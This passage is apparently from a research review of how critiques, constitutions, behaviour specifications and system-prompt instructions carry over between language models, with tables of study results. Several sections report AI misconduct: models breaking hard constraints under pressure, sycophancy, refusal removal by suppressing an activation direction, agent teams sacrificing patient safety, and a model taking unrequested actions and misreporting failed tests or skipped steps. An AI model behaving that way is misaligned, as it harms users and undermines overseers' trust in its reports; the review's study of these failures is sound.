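Critiques can also be used to train a model. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) trained models to reproduce critiques that GPT-4o wrote of flawed answers. They found that the method worked with answers from various sources, so the answers need not come from the model being trained.

*Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty et al., 2025) reports that training Llama 3.1 8B on those GPT-4o critiques raised its average on five math tests from 41.3% to 43.5% but lowered its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 76.9% to 55.6%. The researchers attribute the drop to the training objective, which teaches a model to produce critiques when users want answers.

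Their own method has the student read critiques instead. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, criticizes the student's answer and writes a better one. The student then learns to produce the better answer from the question, its own attempt and the critique. After training, it sees only the question. This raised the math average to 46.9%, compared with 43.7% from training on the teacher's answers alone, and left IFEval almost unchanged at 76.1%. The critiques concern the student's own errors, so the result doesn't test whether lessons from one model's errors help a model that makes different ones.

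Weak critics can be useful in training too. Jin and colleagues trained Phi-4 to answer as it would after reading the small model's critique, and its average IFEval score rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. Training was less stable on science questions, with Qwen3-1.7B as the critic and Qwen3-4B as the student. The student's score rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end. The researchers kept only critiques that led to a correct revision, and checking the revisions requires an answer key that a weak supervisor would often lack.

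Models can also learn to critique by training on their own critiques. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026), a model trained this way revised another model's answers to 30 competition problems. It fixed four wrong answers and made one right answer wrong, raising accuracy from 23.3% to 33.3%. Training on critiques by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 improved its corrections further.

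### Strong to weak or weak to strong

None of these studies ran the same procedure both from stronger to weaker models and from weaker to stronger, and *Artifact Distillation* and CritICL differ in their tasks, authors and baselines. Lessons have helped in both directions, as some did in WikiSkill, so the source does not have to be the stronger model. What the receiving model lacks may matter more than which model is stronger. Weaker models do not always gain more from the same notes. With notes from Opus, Haiku gained 7.1 points and the stronger Sonnet gained only 1.9, but Qwen, which started out ahead of Sonnet, gained 7.0 because it had one large weakness that the notes happened to address.

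The strength of the model writing the critiques seems to matter, but sometimes only a little. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two teachers. Its average across five math tests rose from 27.8% to 50.4% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and to 49.0% with the much weaker S1.1-32B. On one test, the student of the weaker teacher scored 4.4 points higher. The teachers wrote the corrected answers as well as the critiques, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the critiques. In *ToolRM* (2025), a 4B model revised its use of software tools after reading a critique. Its accuracy rose by 11.4 points with a specially trained critic and by 9.4 points with a critic of the same size that lacked this training.

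### Content or added context

Wu and colleagues tested whether CritICL's gains came from what the critiques said. They changed the text in Qwen2.5-72B's prompt and averaged its scores on four math tests. The first row is calculated from their published scores:

| In the prompt | Average |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 46.3% |
| Five ordinary worked examples | 56.8% |
| Small models' wrong answers without critiques | 57.3% |
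| Worked examples found by search | 57.4% |
| Critiques not matched to a type of failure | 57.7% |
| Critiques with shuffled failure labels | 57.8% |
| Matched critiques (static version) | 59.9% |

Most of the improvement over asking the question alone comes from simply including worked examples. Critiques with shuffled labels add one point, and matching the critiques to common failures adds about two more. These results suggest that the critiques' content matters but accounts for only a small part of the total improvement.

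Unmatched critiques looked less useful in another of their experiments. Randomly chosen critiques averaged 44.0% on the same four tests, compared with 46.4% for ordinary examples. The paper labels the critique scores as the 72B model's, but its CritICL figures there are identical to those for the 32B model, so this comparison uses the 32B model's score with ordinary examples. If the critique scores do come from the 32B model, critiques about the wrong kind of mistake can be worse than ordinary examples.

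Jin and colleagues reused critiques in a similar way. They took one of Phi-4-mini's critiques of an answer to a question and attached it to Phi-4's other answers to the same question. The scores show how often Phi-4 was right at least once in 16 attempts:

| Critique that Phi-4 received | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no revision | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| One that had spoiled a right answer | 83.3% | 88.0% |
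| One chosen at random | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| The one written for each answer | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| One that had repaired a wrong answer | 92.4% | 90.9% |

On the science questions, a bad critique removed the whole benefit, so the benefit depended on the critique's content. On IFEval, scores rose 10 points even after a critique that had previously done harm. Most of that improvement probably came from rereading the instructions and trying again. The researchers used the correct answers to pick the best and worst critiques, which no one could do in practice.

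The cleanest comparison comes from a training experiment by Kapusuzoglu and colleagues, who changed only the critiques and kept the questions, the student model's attempts and the corrected answers the same. When trained with critiques of its actual errors, the student scored 55.5% on MATH-500 and 31.7% on AMC23, another set of competition problems. It scored lower, 54.0% and 26.7%, when one generic sentence replaced every critique, and lowest, 53.3% and 18.3%, when the critiques were real but came from unrelated problems. All scores are averages over three training runs.

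## Constitutions and behavior specifications given to different models

Nearly all the experiments so far counted correct answers or completed tasks. Constitutions deal mainly with conduct, such as refusing to help with a crime or not lecturing the user. People usually base them on a view of how a model should behave, not on a record of one model's mistakes, so a constitution may have no source model. The question is then whether one text works for models that misbehave in different ways.

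### Three uses of a constitution

Developers use constitutions in three ways, and "carrying over" means something different in each:

| Use | What the model does with the text | The constitution carries over if |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | Reads it while answering a user | Another model behaves better with the text than without it |
| As a rubric | Reads it while judging answers | Another judge reaches the same verdicts |
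| As a source of training data | Reads it while criticizing and revising its own answers, then trains on the revisions | Another model behaves better after the same training |

A constitution can carry over to a different model for one use and fail for another. For example, a small model might follow a prompt's rule that refusals should be one sentence long, and apply the rule correctly to another model's refusals. But it might also revise its own answers clumsily, and training on those revisions would teach the model to repeat their flaws.

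The studies below are about using constitutions and behavior specifications for judging and training. None measures the behavior of a model with a whole constitution in its prompt, although other researchers have tested short behavioral instructions that way.

### Principles written by one model and applied by another

Developers often train and rank models with preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with a label for the one that a person preferred. The label doesn't include the reason. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, tried to recover the reasons with a program that turns labels into a short constitution:

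1. A model looks at each labeled pair and proposes rules that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. The program groups similar rules and keeps one from each group.
3. The model applies each remaining rule to the pairs. It votes for one of the two answers or marks the rule as irrelevant.
4. The program ranks the rules by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the best few.

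A judge then reads the finished constitution and predicts the labels on new pairs. The score is the share of labels the judge predicts correctly, so it measures agreement with people's choices, not how the judge itself behaves.

On AlpacaEval, a set of labeled answers to everyday requests, GPT-4o matched 72.6% of the labels with no constitution and 68.5% with one. It already had much the same preferences as the people, so a constitution had little to add. To create room for improvement, the researchers reversed every label and had GPT-4o write constitutions from 65 reversed pairs. They gave the one that did best on those pairs to two Claude models and tested it on 65 other pairs:

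| Judge | No constitution | GPT-4o's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 70.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24.2% | 58.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.9% | 59.7% |

GPT-4o gained 44 points, Opus 35 and Haiku 23. The constitution clearly changed the Claude models' verdicts, but a score of 59% on 65 pairs is not clearly better than guessing, which would score at least that high about 11% of the time. In a related test, GPT-3.5-Turbo gained even less from GPT-4o's constitutions, rising from 35.9% to 39.5%.

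Reversing the labels also makes it easier for a judge to score well without applying each principle. The preferred answer is now usually the worse one, and the constitutions contained rules such as choosing the answer with "incorrect or nonsensical logic", so a judge could simply pick whichever answer it would normally reject. Opus would have matched 76% of the labels that way, more than it did with the constitution. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few such rules may bring out an "opposite persona" in the judge. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether Claude and GPT-4o understand each principle in the same way.

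### Different principles that predict the same choices

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of program with six models on three sets of preference data. One set, PRISM, contains people's ratings of conversations, many about social and ethical questions. DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini each wrote a constitution from the PRISM labels and then used it to predict new ones. DeepSeek's predictions matched 65.7% of the new labels, and GPT-4o-mini's matched 66.0%.

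The principles from DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini had little in common. DeepSeek's list favored answers that show understanding of the user's concern or fully embody a character's traits, while the list from GPT-4o-mini favored answers that invite the user to say more or give practical advice about cash flow. The researchers chose this pair of runs because the scores matched, so the example doesn't show how often such pairs occur.

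At most one of the two lists can be the complete explanation of why people chose as they did. A wrong rule can succeed through correlation. Suppose that people prefer accurate answers and that the accurate answers in a data set also tend to be longer. The rules "choose the more accurate answer" and "choose the longer answer" will then agree on most pairs. A second model could apply the length rule as successfully as the first model, even though no one who labeled the data cared about length. The rule would fail on new data in which the accurate answers were short.

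A judge can also succeed without relying much on the principles. Half of the principles in DeepSeek's list applied to no more than about 2% of the training pairs, and half of those in GPT-4o-mini's to no more than about 7%. When few principles apply, or when they conflict, the judge falls back on its own preferences, which may already resemble people's. To measure this, Clifford and colleagues replaced the judge with a simple count of the principles' votes. The count and the judge agreed on only 73.4% of pairs, and the judge was more accurate (64.5% against 60.7%). When a constitution appears to work in a new model, the result may therefore come from preferences that the model already had.

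### Whether judges read a principle alike

A more direct test is to give several judges one principle at a time. Clifford and colleagues sampled ten principles written by each of the six models and had all six apply them to the same pairs:

| | Agree on whether the principle applies | Agree on which answer it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 82.8% | 72.2% |
| The same model, run twice | 87.0% | 80.5% |

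The second column covers only the cases where both judges thought the principle applied, so guessing would give about 50% agreement. Different models disagreed on 28% of these cases, but a single model disagreed with itself on nearly 20%. Most of the disagreement therefore reflects principles too vague for any judge to apply consistently, and changing the model adds about 8 points. Some of that increase comes from the weakest judge, GPT-5.4-nano. The other five models agreed with one another about 75% of the time.

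More careful wording did not solve the problem. The researchers had models rewrite weak principles after seeing examples where the principles succeeded and failed. The new versions often included exceptions, such as preferring specific details "unless they are irrelevant, incorrect, or reduce clarity". Agreement between the judge and the simple count rose to 78.4%. But different models agreed on which answer a principle favors about as often as before, at 73.0%, and agreed slightly less often on whether a principle applied. Longer rules may leave less open to the judge's interpretation but give weaker models more conditions to get wrong.

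### Constitutions that describe a model

Other researchers use "constitution" to mean a list of rules describing how a model actually behaves. In *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*, Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues (2026) made small changes to a prompt, such as adding, removing or replacing one idea, and recorded whether each change had a chosen effect. A model then summarized the pattern as a list of good and bad strategies, and their program revised the list to predict the results better.

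One task was to make a simple algebra problem hard enough that the target model got it wrong, so the results concern accuracy and not conduct. Within four edits, unguided changes succeeded on 13% of problems for GPT-5, and changes guided by its list succeeded on 62%. For o4-mini, the success rate rose from 10% to 87%. Because each model had its own list, the lists show which weaknesses the models share:

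| Change to the problem | GPT-5 | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an exponent or another nonlinear term | Effective | Effective | Effective | Effective |
| Add a variable that the answer doesn't need | Effective | Ineffective | Ineffective | Ineffective |
| Replace one arithmetic operation with another | Ineffective | Ineffective | Not listed | Effective |
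| Change a number | Ineffective | Not listed | Ineffective | Ineffective |

Some rules hold for all four models and others for only one. If a developer turned these lists into lessons, advice to take care with exponents might help every model, but a warning about irrelevant variables would suit only GPT-5.

The differences may be partly noise. Models using one of the math lists to predict whether a change would work were right 67% to 78% of the time, compared with about half for guessing. The published success rates also cover only each model using its own list. Applying GPT-5's list to Gemini would measure how much the lists' different wording matters.

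### Whether models follow published specifications

Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec for its own. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow these two documents and a 2022 set of rules for Sparrow, an earlier Google DeepMind chatbot. GPT-4.1 wrote test prompts for each of 118 statements from these documents, and the researchers kept 20 per statement. In one prompt, a student who has just failed an exam asks for encouragement, which tests a rule about being optimistic without making false promises. Sixteen models answered, and a judge model with the relevant statement in its prompt decided whether each answer complied.

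The main test measured how often each developer's models complied with that developer's own document, as scored by that developer's own judge. Anthropic's models complied 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. These scores don't show which developer's models behave best, because the documents and judges differed.

Claude models followed OpenAI's Model Spec better overall than OpenAI's own models did, but they did poorly on its rule about refusals, which calls for a brief apology and a brief statement that the assistant can't help. Claude's refusals were often long and sometimes judgmental, while GPT-4.1's were short. So a model can follow most of a document written for a different model and still miss the parts that reflect one company's style.

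Some low scores reflect a rule's wording rather than bad conduct. OpenAI's rule on imminent harm calls for a disclaimer and generic advice, so judges marked several models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, which could have saved someone's life in that situation. A less literal reading of the rule would have led to a different verdict.

### Correcting for an easier document

A model may score higher on its own developer's document only because that document is easier to follow. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, dealt with this by including models whose developers had written neither document. They split Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec into separate rules and kept those that a model could obey or break in a single response. They tested each rule with a direct request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and an attempt to pressure the model into breaking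 it. Claude Opus 4.5 judged the answers. The score for a document is

1 − Σ*wᵢvᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ*

where *vᵢ* is the average violation of rule *i*, from 0 for full compliance to 1 for a clear breach. The weight *wᵢ* is 5 for rules worded with "must" or "shall" and 1.5 for those worded with "should".

All six models scored higher on Anthropic's constitution. For the three unrelated models, the difference was 8.1 points (Gemini 2.5 Flash), 8.4 (Gemma 2 9B) and 12.3 (Llama 3.1 8B). Their average, 9.6 points, is an estimate of how much easier that document is. The method, called difference in differences, subtracts it from the difference for each of the other models:

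| Model | Own document minus the other | Same difference for unrelated models | Own-document advantage (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.4 | +9.6 | +3.8 (−1.6 to 9.1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.1 | +9.6 | +2.5 (−2.8 to 7.8) |
| GPT-4o | −12.3 | −9.6 | −2.7 (−7.2 to 1.8) |

The correction removes most of the Claude models' apparent advantage on their own constitution and most of GPT-4o's apparent disadvantage on the Model Spec. All three intervals include zero, but they are wide enough that Haiku could have a real advantage of several points. The correction is also rough, because it assumes that the constitution is easier by the same amount for every model, and that amount varies by more than 4 points among the three unrelated models.

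Rhodes and Singer call rules worded with "must" or "shall" hard constraints. Every model faced the same tests of these rules, so their results can be compared without correction. GPT-4o broke the hard constraints in its own developer's Model Spec in 36.2% of tests, almost twice as often as the two Claude models from a rival company (19.5% and 19.1%). It broke 70.7% of these constraints at least once. On the hard constraints in the Claude models' own constitution, Haiku had no violations in 88 tests and Sonnet had three in 87.

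GPT-4o was also much easier to push into breaking rules. Across all the documents in the study, which included financial regulations and AI laws, its score was 21 points lower under pressure than on direct requests, while the Claude models' scores did not fall.

An Anthropic model judged these tests, which might have favored Claude. Rhodes and Singer had a Google model and an OpenAI model rejudge a sample of the same answers. The violation rate for GPT-4o on its own hard constraints ranged from 22.5% to 42.5% depending on the judge, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But the OpenAI judge was the harshest on GPT-4o, and changing judges hardly affected the overall ranking of the models. Violations may be somewhat overstated for every model, because rule extraction sometimes dropped an exception.

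### Training on a document and reading it

The study tested an August 2024 version of GPT-4o on a version of the Model Spec from 16 months later, so OpenAI could not have trained the model on that text. The result therefore does not show that training a model on its developer's specification achieves little.

Rhodes and Singer therefore also tested GPT-5.5, released four months after the document. On the direct requests and pressure tests alone, GPT-5.5 broke 31.7% of the hard constraints, about halfway between GPT-4o (41.5%) and the Claude models (22.0% and 23.2%). It is unclear from the study whether the improvement came from training on the document or from better training in general.

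The models ranked in almost the same order on both documents. A likely reason is that the documents require many of the same things, so a model trained to be honest and hard to manipulate will do well on either. This would explain why Claude models can follow most of the Model Spec without training on it but fail on the length of refusals, where OpenAI's preference is more particular.

These results don't show what happens when a model reads a specification, because Rhodes and Singer describe only the judge as seeing the rules. A Claude model that writes long refusals by default might shorten them if the rule were in its prompt. Researchers could check this by running the same tests on each model with and without the document in the prompt. If GPT-4o broke far fewer hard constraints with the Model Spec in its prompt, its failures would come from not knowing the rules. If it still broke them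 under pressure, adding more text would probably not help.

### Constitutional training on small models

Anthropic introduced constitutional training in 2022 under the name Constitutional AI, with a model of about 52 billion parameters. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated it on Llama 3 8B, using Anthropic's published principles:

1. Zhang first trained Llama to follow instructions, then had it answer questions designed to draw out harmful replies.
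2. Llama criticized each answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it.
3. Zhang trained Llama on about 10,000 of the rewritten answers.
4. The trained model answered each question twice, and GPT-4o chose the less harmful answer according to a principle.
5. Zhang trained the model on about 5,000 of these choices, which made the preferred kind of answer more likely.

On a set of harmful requests, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%. Helpfulness also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10 on a test of two-turn conversations. Most of that loss came in the second turn, where the score fell from 5.28 to 4.28, while the first-turn score fell from 6.84 to 6.63. The principles therefore made a much smaller model safer but less helpful. The study has no scores for the model after step 3, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from Llama's revisions and how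 much from GPT-4o's choices.

The finished model also showed signs of collapse, or degenerate output. In some conversations it kept repeating closing pleasantries, such as wishing the user a great day. Zhang traced this to the rewritten answers in step 2. Many of them contained strings of repeated emojis, and Llama learned the repetition along with the safer content.

Zhang concludes that a model can improve itself this way only once it is large enough, but one small model is weak evidence for that. The original experiment also used a different base model and a different training method, and deleting the emojis might have prevented the collapse. Still, the case shows how this use of a constitution can fail even when the principles are sound. The target model learns from the text it writes in response to the principles, so it also learns the flaws in that text.

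Models also differ in how well they criticize their own answers. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Phan (2025) gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters the same instructions for criticizing and revising their answers to 90 harmful requests. They first removed each model's tendency to refuse by suppressing one direction in its internal activity, so that any improvement would come from the criticism. They did not train the models on the results, so the study covers only the step of constitutional AI that produces the training data.

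The two models based on Llama improved a great deal, especially a version trained to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 improved only a little. They often failed to identify harmful answers, and some of their criticisms included ways to improve the harmful content, so they would need help recognizing harm. Llama 3.1 usually identified the harm but added a warning instead of removing the harmful content, so it would need a firmer instruction to remove it.

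Removing refusals may have caused some of these differences, because it damaged some models more than others. On a test of everyday moral judgments, where guessing scores about 50%, Qwen fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, while Llama 3.1 fell only from 60.2% to 59.4%. The question format partly explains Qwen's failure, because Qwen almost always answered "no" when asked whether an action was wrong but could still pick out harmful situations in most multiple-choice questions. Chacón Menke and Phan suggest writing different prompts for different models, which would adapt the constitution's instructions to each target much as MASA adapted skills.

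Zhang proposes having a more capable model check the revisions before training. That would remove some of the target model's flaws from the data, but part of the lesson would then come from the stronger model. Training Qwen on revisions written by the better Llama model would show whether Qwen can learn the behavior from examples it can't produce itself.

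## Standing instructions on conduct across models and model upgrades

Most developers who want to influence a model's conduct write short instructions in the system prompt, which the model reads before every conversation, rather than training it on a constitution. They often keep those instructions when they replace the model. The experiments in this section measure conduct, such as whether a model flatters users or breaks a policy under pressure. The advice from AI companies that follows is mostly about how well models do their tasks.

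### One instruction for eight models

A prompt that tells a model to put accuracy first can make it much less sycophantic, but it can also make it cold. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models in conversations where another model played a user who sent five messages and pressed for a particular response. In the paper's example, a team lead is frustrated that a colleague missed a deadline and insists that the delay was deliberate. A good assistant acknowledges the frustration and says that the evidence doesn't show intent.

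In 390 scenarios, a judge model checked for sycophancy, such as giving way without new evidence or praising the user too much. In another 110, it checked for failures of validation, such as ignoring or distorting what the user had said about their feelings.

With an ordinary system prompt, the models were sycophantic in 26.2% to 64.4% of the scenarios. The accuracy prompt lowered the rate for every model, by between 24.3 points (GPT-6 Astra) and 57.0 points (Gemini 3.8 Flash). But validation failures became more common in all eight, and the increase was statistically significant in five:

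| Model | Validation failures, ordinary prompt | Validation failures, accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.5% | 41.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 26.4% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 25.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.9% | 15.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.8% | 12.8% |

Reruns with the same prompt changed the validation rates by 4 to 11 points, so the 11-point increase for Claude Fable 5.1 is less certain than the others. The larger increases are well outside that range.

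Whether the accuracy prompt is worth using depends on how the model tends to fail. Gemini was sycophantic in almost two-thirds of the scenarios and rarely cold. Grok had the lowest sycophancy rate of the eight models and was already the coldest, so it had less to gain from the prompt, which also made it colder. A developer who wrote the prompt after seeing Gemini flatter users, then tested Grok only for sycophancy, would see the improvement but miss the added coldness.

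The exact wording was not the main problem. On a subset of 200 scenarios, an accuracy prompt of only three sentences increased validation failures for three of four models, and a version that explicitly allowed warmth still did so for two. Pulipaka and colleagues then wrote a balanced prompt, which kept the rules about holding a position under pressure but also told the model to recognize what users share about themselves. It reduced sycophancy in all four models they tried:

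| Model | Sycophancy, ordinary prompt | Sycophancy, balanced prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 24.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% | 28.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 8.2% |

None of the four had more than two validation failures in 110 scenarios. These results are probably optimistic, because Pulipaka and colleagues adjusted the prompt by hand to do well on their own benchmark. That prompt also left 5 to 18 points more sycophancy than the accuracy prompt did.

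### A short guardrail and a long one

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) compared two instructions against sycophancy on eight versions of Gemini from three generations. The models answered 350 prompts designed to invite sycophancy, including demands for praise and false claims from supposed experts. A judge model scored each answer from 1 (not sycophantic) to 5.

The simple guardrail was an instruction to value truth over agreement and to challenge false premises. The longer protocol made the model write out three steps before answering: decide whether the user was adopting a persona, check the facts, and state whether to agree or challenge. The average score was 2.21 with no guardrail, 1.16 with the simple one and 1.42 with the protocol. The simple guardrail did better on seven of the eight versions. On demands for praise, the worst category, it cut the average from 3.27 to 1.28.

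This doesn't establish that short instructions are better in general, because the two texts also differ in content. The simple guardrail specifies which response the model should favor, while the protocol leaves that decision open. Checking facts may also be of little use when a user only wants praise for being clever.

The scores also have weaknesses. The main judge was Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, one of the eight versions under test, and the five people who checked a sample of its scores included Keough and members of his family. An outside judge, DeepSeek V3, gave scores 0.34 points lower on average, so the Gemini judge does not seem to have been lenient. More importantly, every prompt invited sycophancy, so the audit could not show whether the guardrail made models cold or made them contradict users who were right.

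Both studies show that one text can improve the conduct of many models. Because the researchers wrote the instructions for models in general, the studies do not show that a lesson learned from one model's failures helps another. The instructions probably worked on so many models because sycophancy is a common failure. Every model in the FIGS study was sycophantic in at least a quarter of the scenarios, so each had plenty of errors for the accuracy prompt to fix.

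### Moving an agent to a new model

An agent often has a file that describes its role, rules and past decisions. Developers who switch to a new model usually load the same file and expect the agent to behave as before. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested this expectation with three models from different families.

They wrote one file and gave it to all three. It told the agent that rules are not negotiable and that pressure is "a signal, not a command". It also contained three invented memories of resisting pressure, such as refusing a manager's request to skip a verification step. Each run had three stages:

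1. The researchers asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure.
2. The agent chose between several actions in a workplace scenario. Some versions added pressure, such as urgency or an argument that the rule no longer made sense.
3. The user challenged the choice, and the agent decided again.

An independent model judged whether the final choice followed the policy. The 12 basic scenarios, each from a different regulated field, had 96 versions in total. Each model ran every version five times in each of four conditions, for 5,760 runs in total across the models. The table shows how often the final choice complied. For GLM and DeepSeek, the rates without the file are calculated from the published effects.

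| Model | Without the file | With the file | Effect of the file (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.0% | 93.8% | −0.2 (−2.9 to 2.3) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 93.3% | 94.5% | +1.2 (−2.1 to 4.8) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.2% | 97.1% | +5.8 (3.3 to 8.7) |

With the file loaded, switching the agent between GLM and Gemma changed compliance by 3.3 points, and switching it between DeepSeek and Gemma changed compliance by 2.5 points. Switching between GLM and DeepSeek changed it by only 0.7 points, which could easily be chance. Reloading the same file onto the same model changed it by at most 0.8 points.

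The file caused much of this difference. Gemma complied least often of the three models without it and most often with it. The file removed about two-thirds of Gemma's violations but had no clear effect on the other two models, which had nearly as many violations without it. Its effect on Gemma was largest, at 10 points, when someone argued that the rule did not apply.

Kang and colleagues also asked whether the file or the new model had more influence after each move. They counted the file as having more influence if the agent's score on the new model was closer to its score on the old model than to the new model's score without the file. Otherwise, they counted the new model as having more influence. By this test, the file had more influence in moves to Gemma, and the new model had more in moves to GLM. In moves to DeepSeek, the result depended on the old model, but the differences were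 small.

An agent's behavior can change with its model even when the test result is "the file dominates." When the agent moved from GLM to Gemma, its compliance changed by 3.3 points. The test gave that result only because the file had changed Gemma's compliance by more.

The shifts between models are also uncertain. The interval for the 2.5-point change runs from 0.1 to 5.3, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. The evidence that the file helped Gemma is stronger.

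In every run, with or without the file, the judge rated the agent's stated commitment to the rules at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking the new model about its intentions would not have revealed any of these differences. Adding a note to the file telling the agent that its "backend infrastructure" had changed and that it should keep to its principles made no significant difference to any model.

The researchers wrote the file, so this experiment tests whether one text has the same effect on different models. Memories that an agent writes itself might depend more on the model that wrote them. Kang and colleagues cite a study by Goyal and Ray in which notes with a fixed structure survived a model upgrade, while compressed free-text notes shifted accuracy by 9 to 13 points, depending on the direction of the move. That result concerns task accuracy, but it suggests that agents that write their own standing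 rules may lose more when moved to another model than this experiment shows.

### A safety document written by another agent

Agents can also write conduct instructions for each other. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied teams in which a manager divided a programming job among eight other agents. In one task, the team built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team's instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Doing both was impossible, so the finished program showed which goal the team had favored.

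Teams of agents often gave less weight to safety than a single agent did. The sepsis detection rate of the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than that of a single agent's program with Claude Mythos Preview, and about one point lower with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agents in teams tended to stay within their own part of the job, and they less often tested the whole program or fixed the harm they found.

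The researchers had the manager write a safety specification and share it with the other agents before work began. Compared with an ordinary team, and adjusting for the model, this raised the share of cases caught by about 15 percentage points. Making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system raised it by 26 points, and doing both raised it by 32. With the specification alone, agents did not test the whole program or discover harm more often. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made each agent more cautious in its own part.

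All nine agents in a team ran on the same model, so the experiment did not test transfer between models. The researchers repeated it with five Claude models, but each model's manager wrote a new document for agents running on that model, based on the task rather than on earlier failures. The document alone helped inconsistently across models, while combining it with a safety lead worked most reliably.

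The released software lets every agent in a team use a different model, so a direct test would be possible. Researchers could give one manager's document to several teams, each running on a different model, and compare the results with those from documents written by each team's own manager.

*DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026), a study of everyday safety advice, comes closer to lessons drawn from behavior, but it also doesn't swap one model for another. It collects 195 conversations in which something that happened earlier makes an ordinary request dangerous. For example, a user cuts raw chicken on a board and later asks about preparing tomatoes on it. The study tried EchoSafe, a system in which a model reflects on its conversations, stores safety insights and retrieves them later.

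EchoSafe raised the share of conversations that Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct handled safely from 2.9% to 7.9%. For the Thinking version of the same model, the share rose from 6.2% to 13.0%. These gains show that stored lessons can improve conduct a little in small models, but each model built its own memory, and Deng and colleagues did not give either model the other's.

### What companies tell developers to change

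When developers upgrade to a new model, they often keep instructions they wrote to correct the old one. This transfers lessons between models on a large scale, and both OpenAI and Anthropic warn that it can cause problems. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises against carrying over every old instruction, because earlier models needed more help staying on track. The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back* reports that OpenAI wants developers to start from the smallest prompt that does the job. OpenAI released this advice in April 2026, before its GPT-6 models.

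Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* covers its current models and names several instructions that no longer suit some of them. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes similar changes to Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Examples from the three guides include:

| Old instruction | Newer model | Advice | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
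| "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Write "Use this tool when..." | These models follow the system prompt more closely and may use the tool too often |
| Check your work before finishing | Claude Opus 5 | Delete it | The model already checks its work, so the instruction leads to excessive checking |
| A long block against lists and bold text | Claude Fable 5.1 | Delete or shorten it | The model already uses less formatting and may leave out structure that readers need |
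| Write no comments in code by default | Claude 5 models | Match the surrounding code | Newer models can judge when comments are useful |
| Follow a detailed step-by-step process | GPT-5.5 | Reduce or remove it | It can add noise, limit the search for solutions and make answers mechanical |

The instruction to check one's work is the clearest example of a rule whose effect depends on the model. Anthropic generally recommends it for Claude models because checking reliably catches errors, especially in programming and mathematics, but makes an exception for Opus 5. In Ren and colleagues' terms, the rule probably has a lower activation precision for Opus 5. However, the drawback Anthropic mentions is extra time and tokens, not wrong answers.

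Whoff's *Claude Fable 5 dropped this morning* also quotes Anthropic's statement that skills written for earlier models are "often too prescriptive" for Fable 5 and can lower the quality of its output. Whoff considered 13 of 31 skills obsolete by noon on release day.

Newer models do not always need fewer instructions. In 2025, Anthropic warned that developers might have to ask Claude 4 models explicitly for extra effort that earlier models had made unprompted. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.1 still offered an instruction that began "You MUST plan extensively before each function call", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI publishes prompting guide for GPT-5.1*. By contrast, prompts for Fable 5 should work well on Fable 5.1 unchanged, according to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*.

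### Instructions that companies keep or add

The instructions that companies want removed are mostly about style, thoroughness or method, but Anthropic often recommends adding instructions about honesty and permission to act. Fable 5 sometimes takes actions that nobody requested, such as drafting an email, so Anthropic suggests telling it to report its findings and wait when a user is only describing a problem. Anthropic also suggests an instruction to "report outcomes faithfully", including failed tests and skipped steps. A more capable model may need less advice on how to write code but still need instructions on when to stop.

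Anthropic recommends the same instructions on payments and financial records for all its current models. For example, Claude should never send a payment itself, and should say something was checked only if a tool result showed it. Anthropic asks developers to copy the instructions word for word, but also to test them, because they can change how Claude handles ordinary work.

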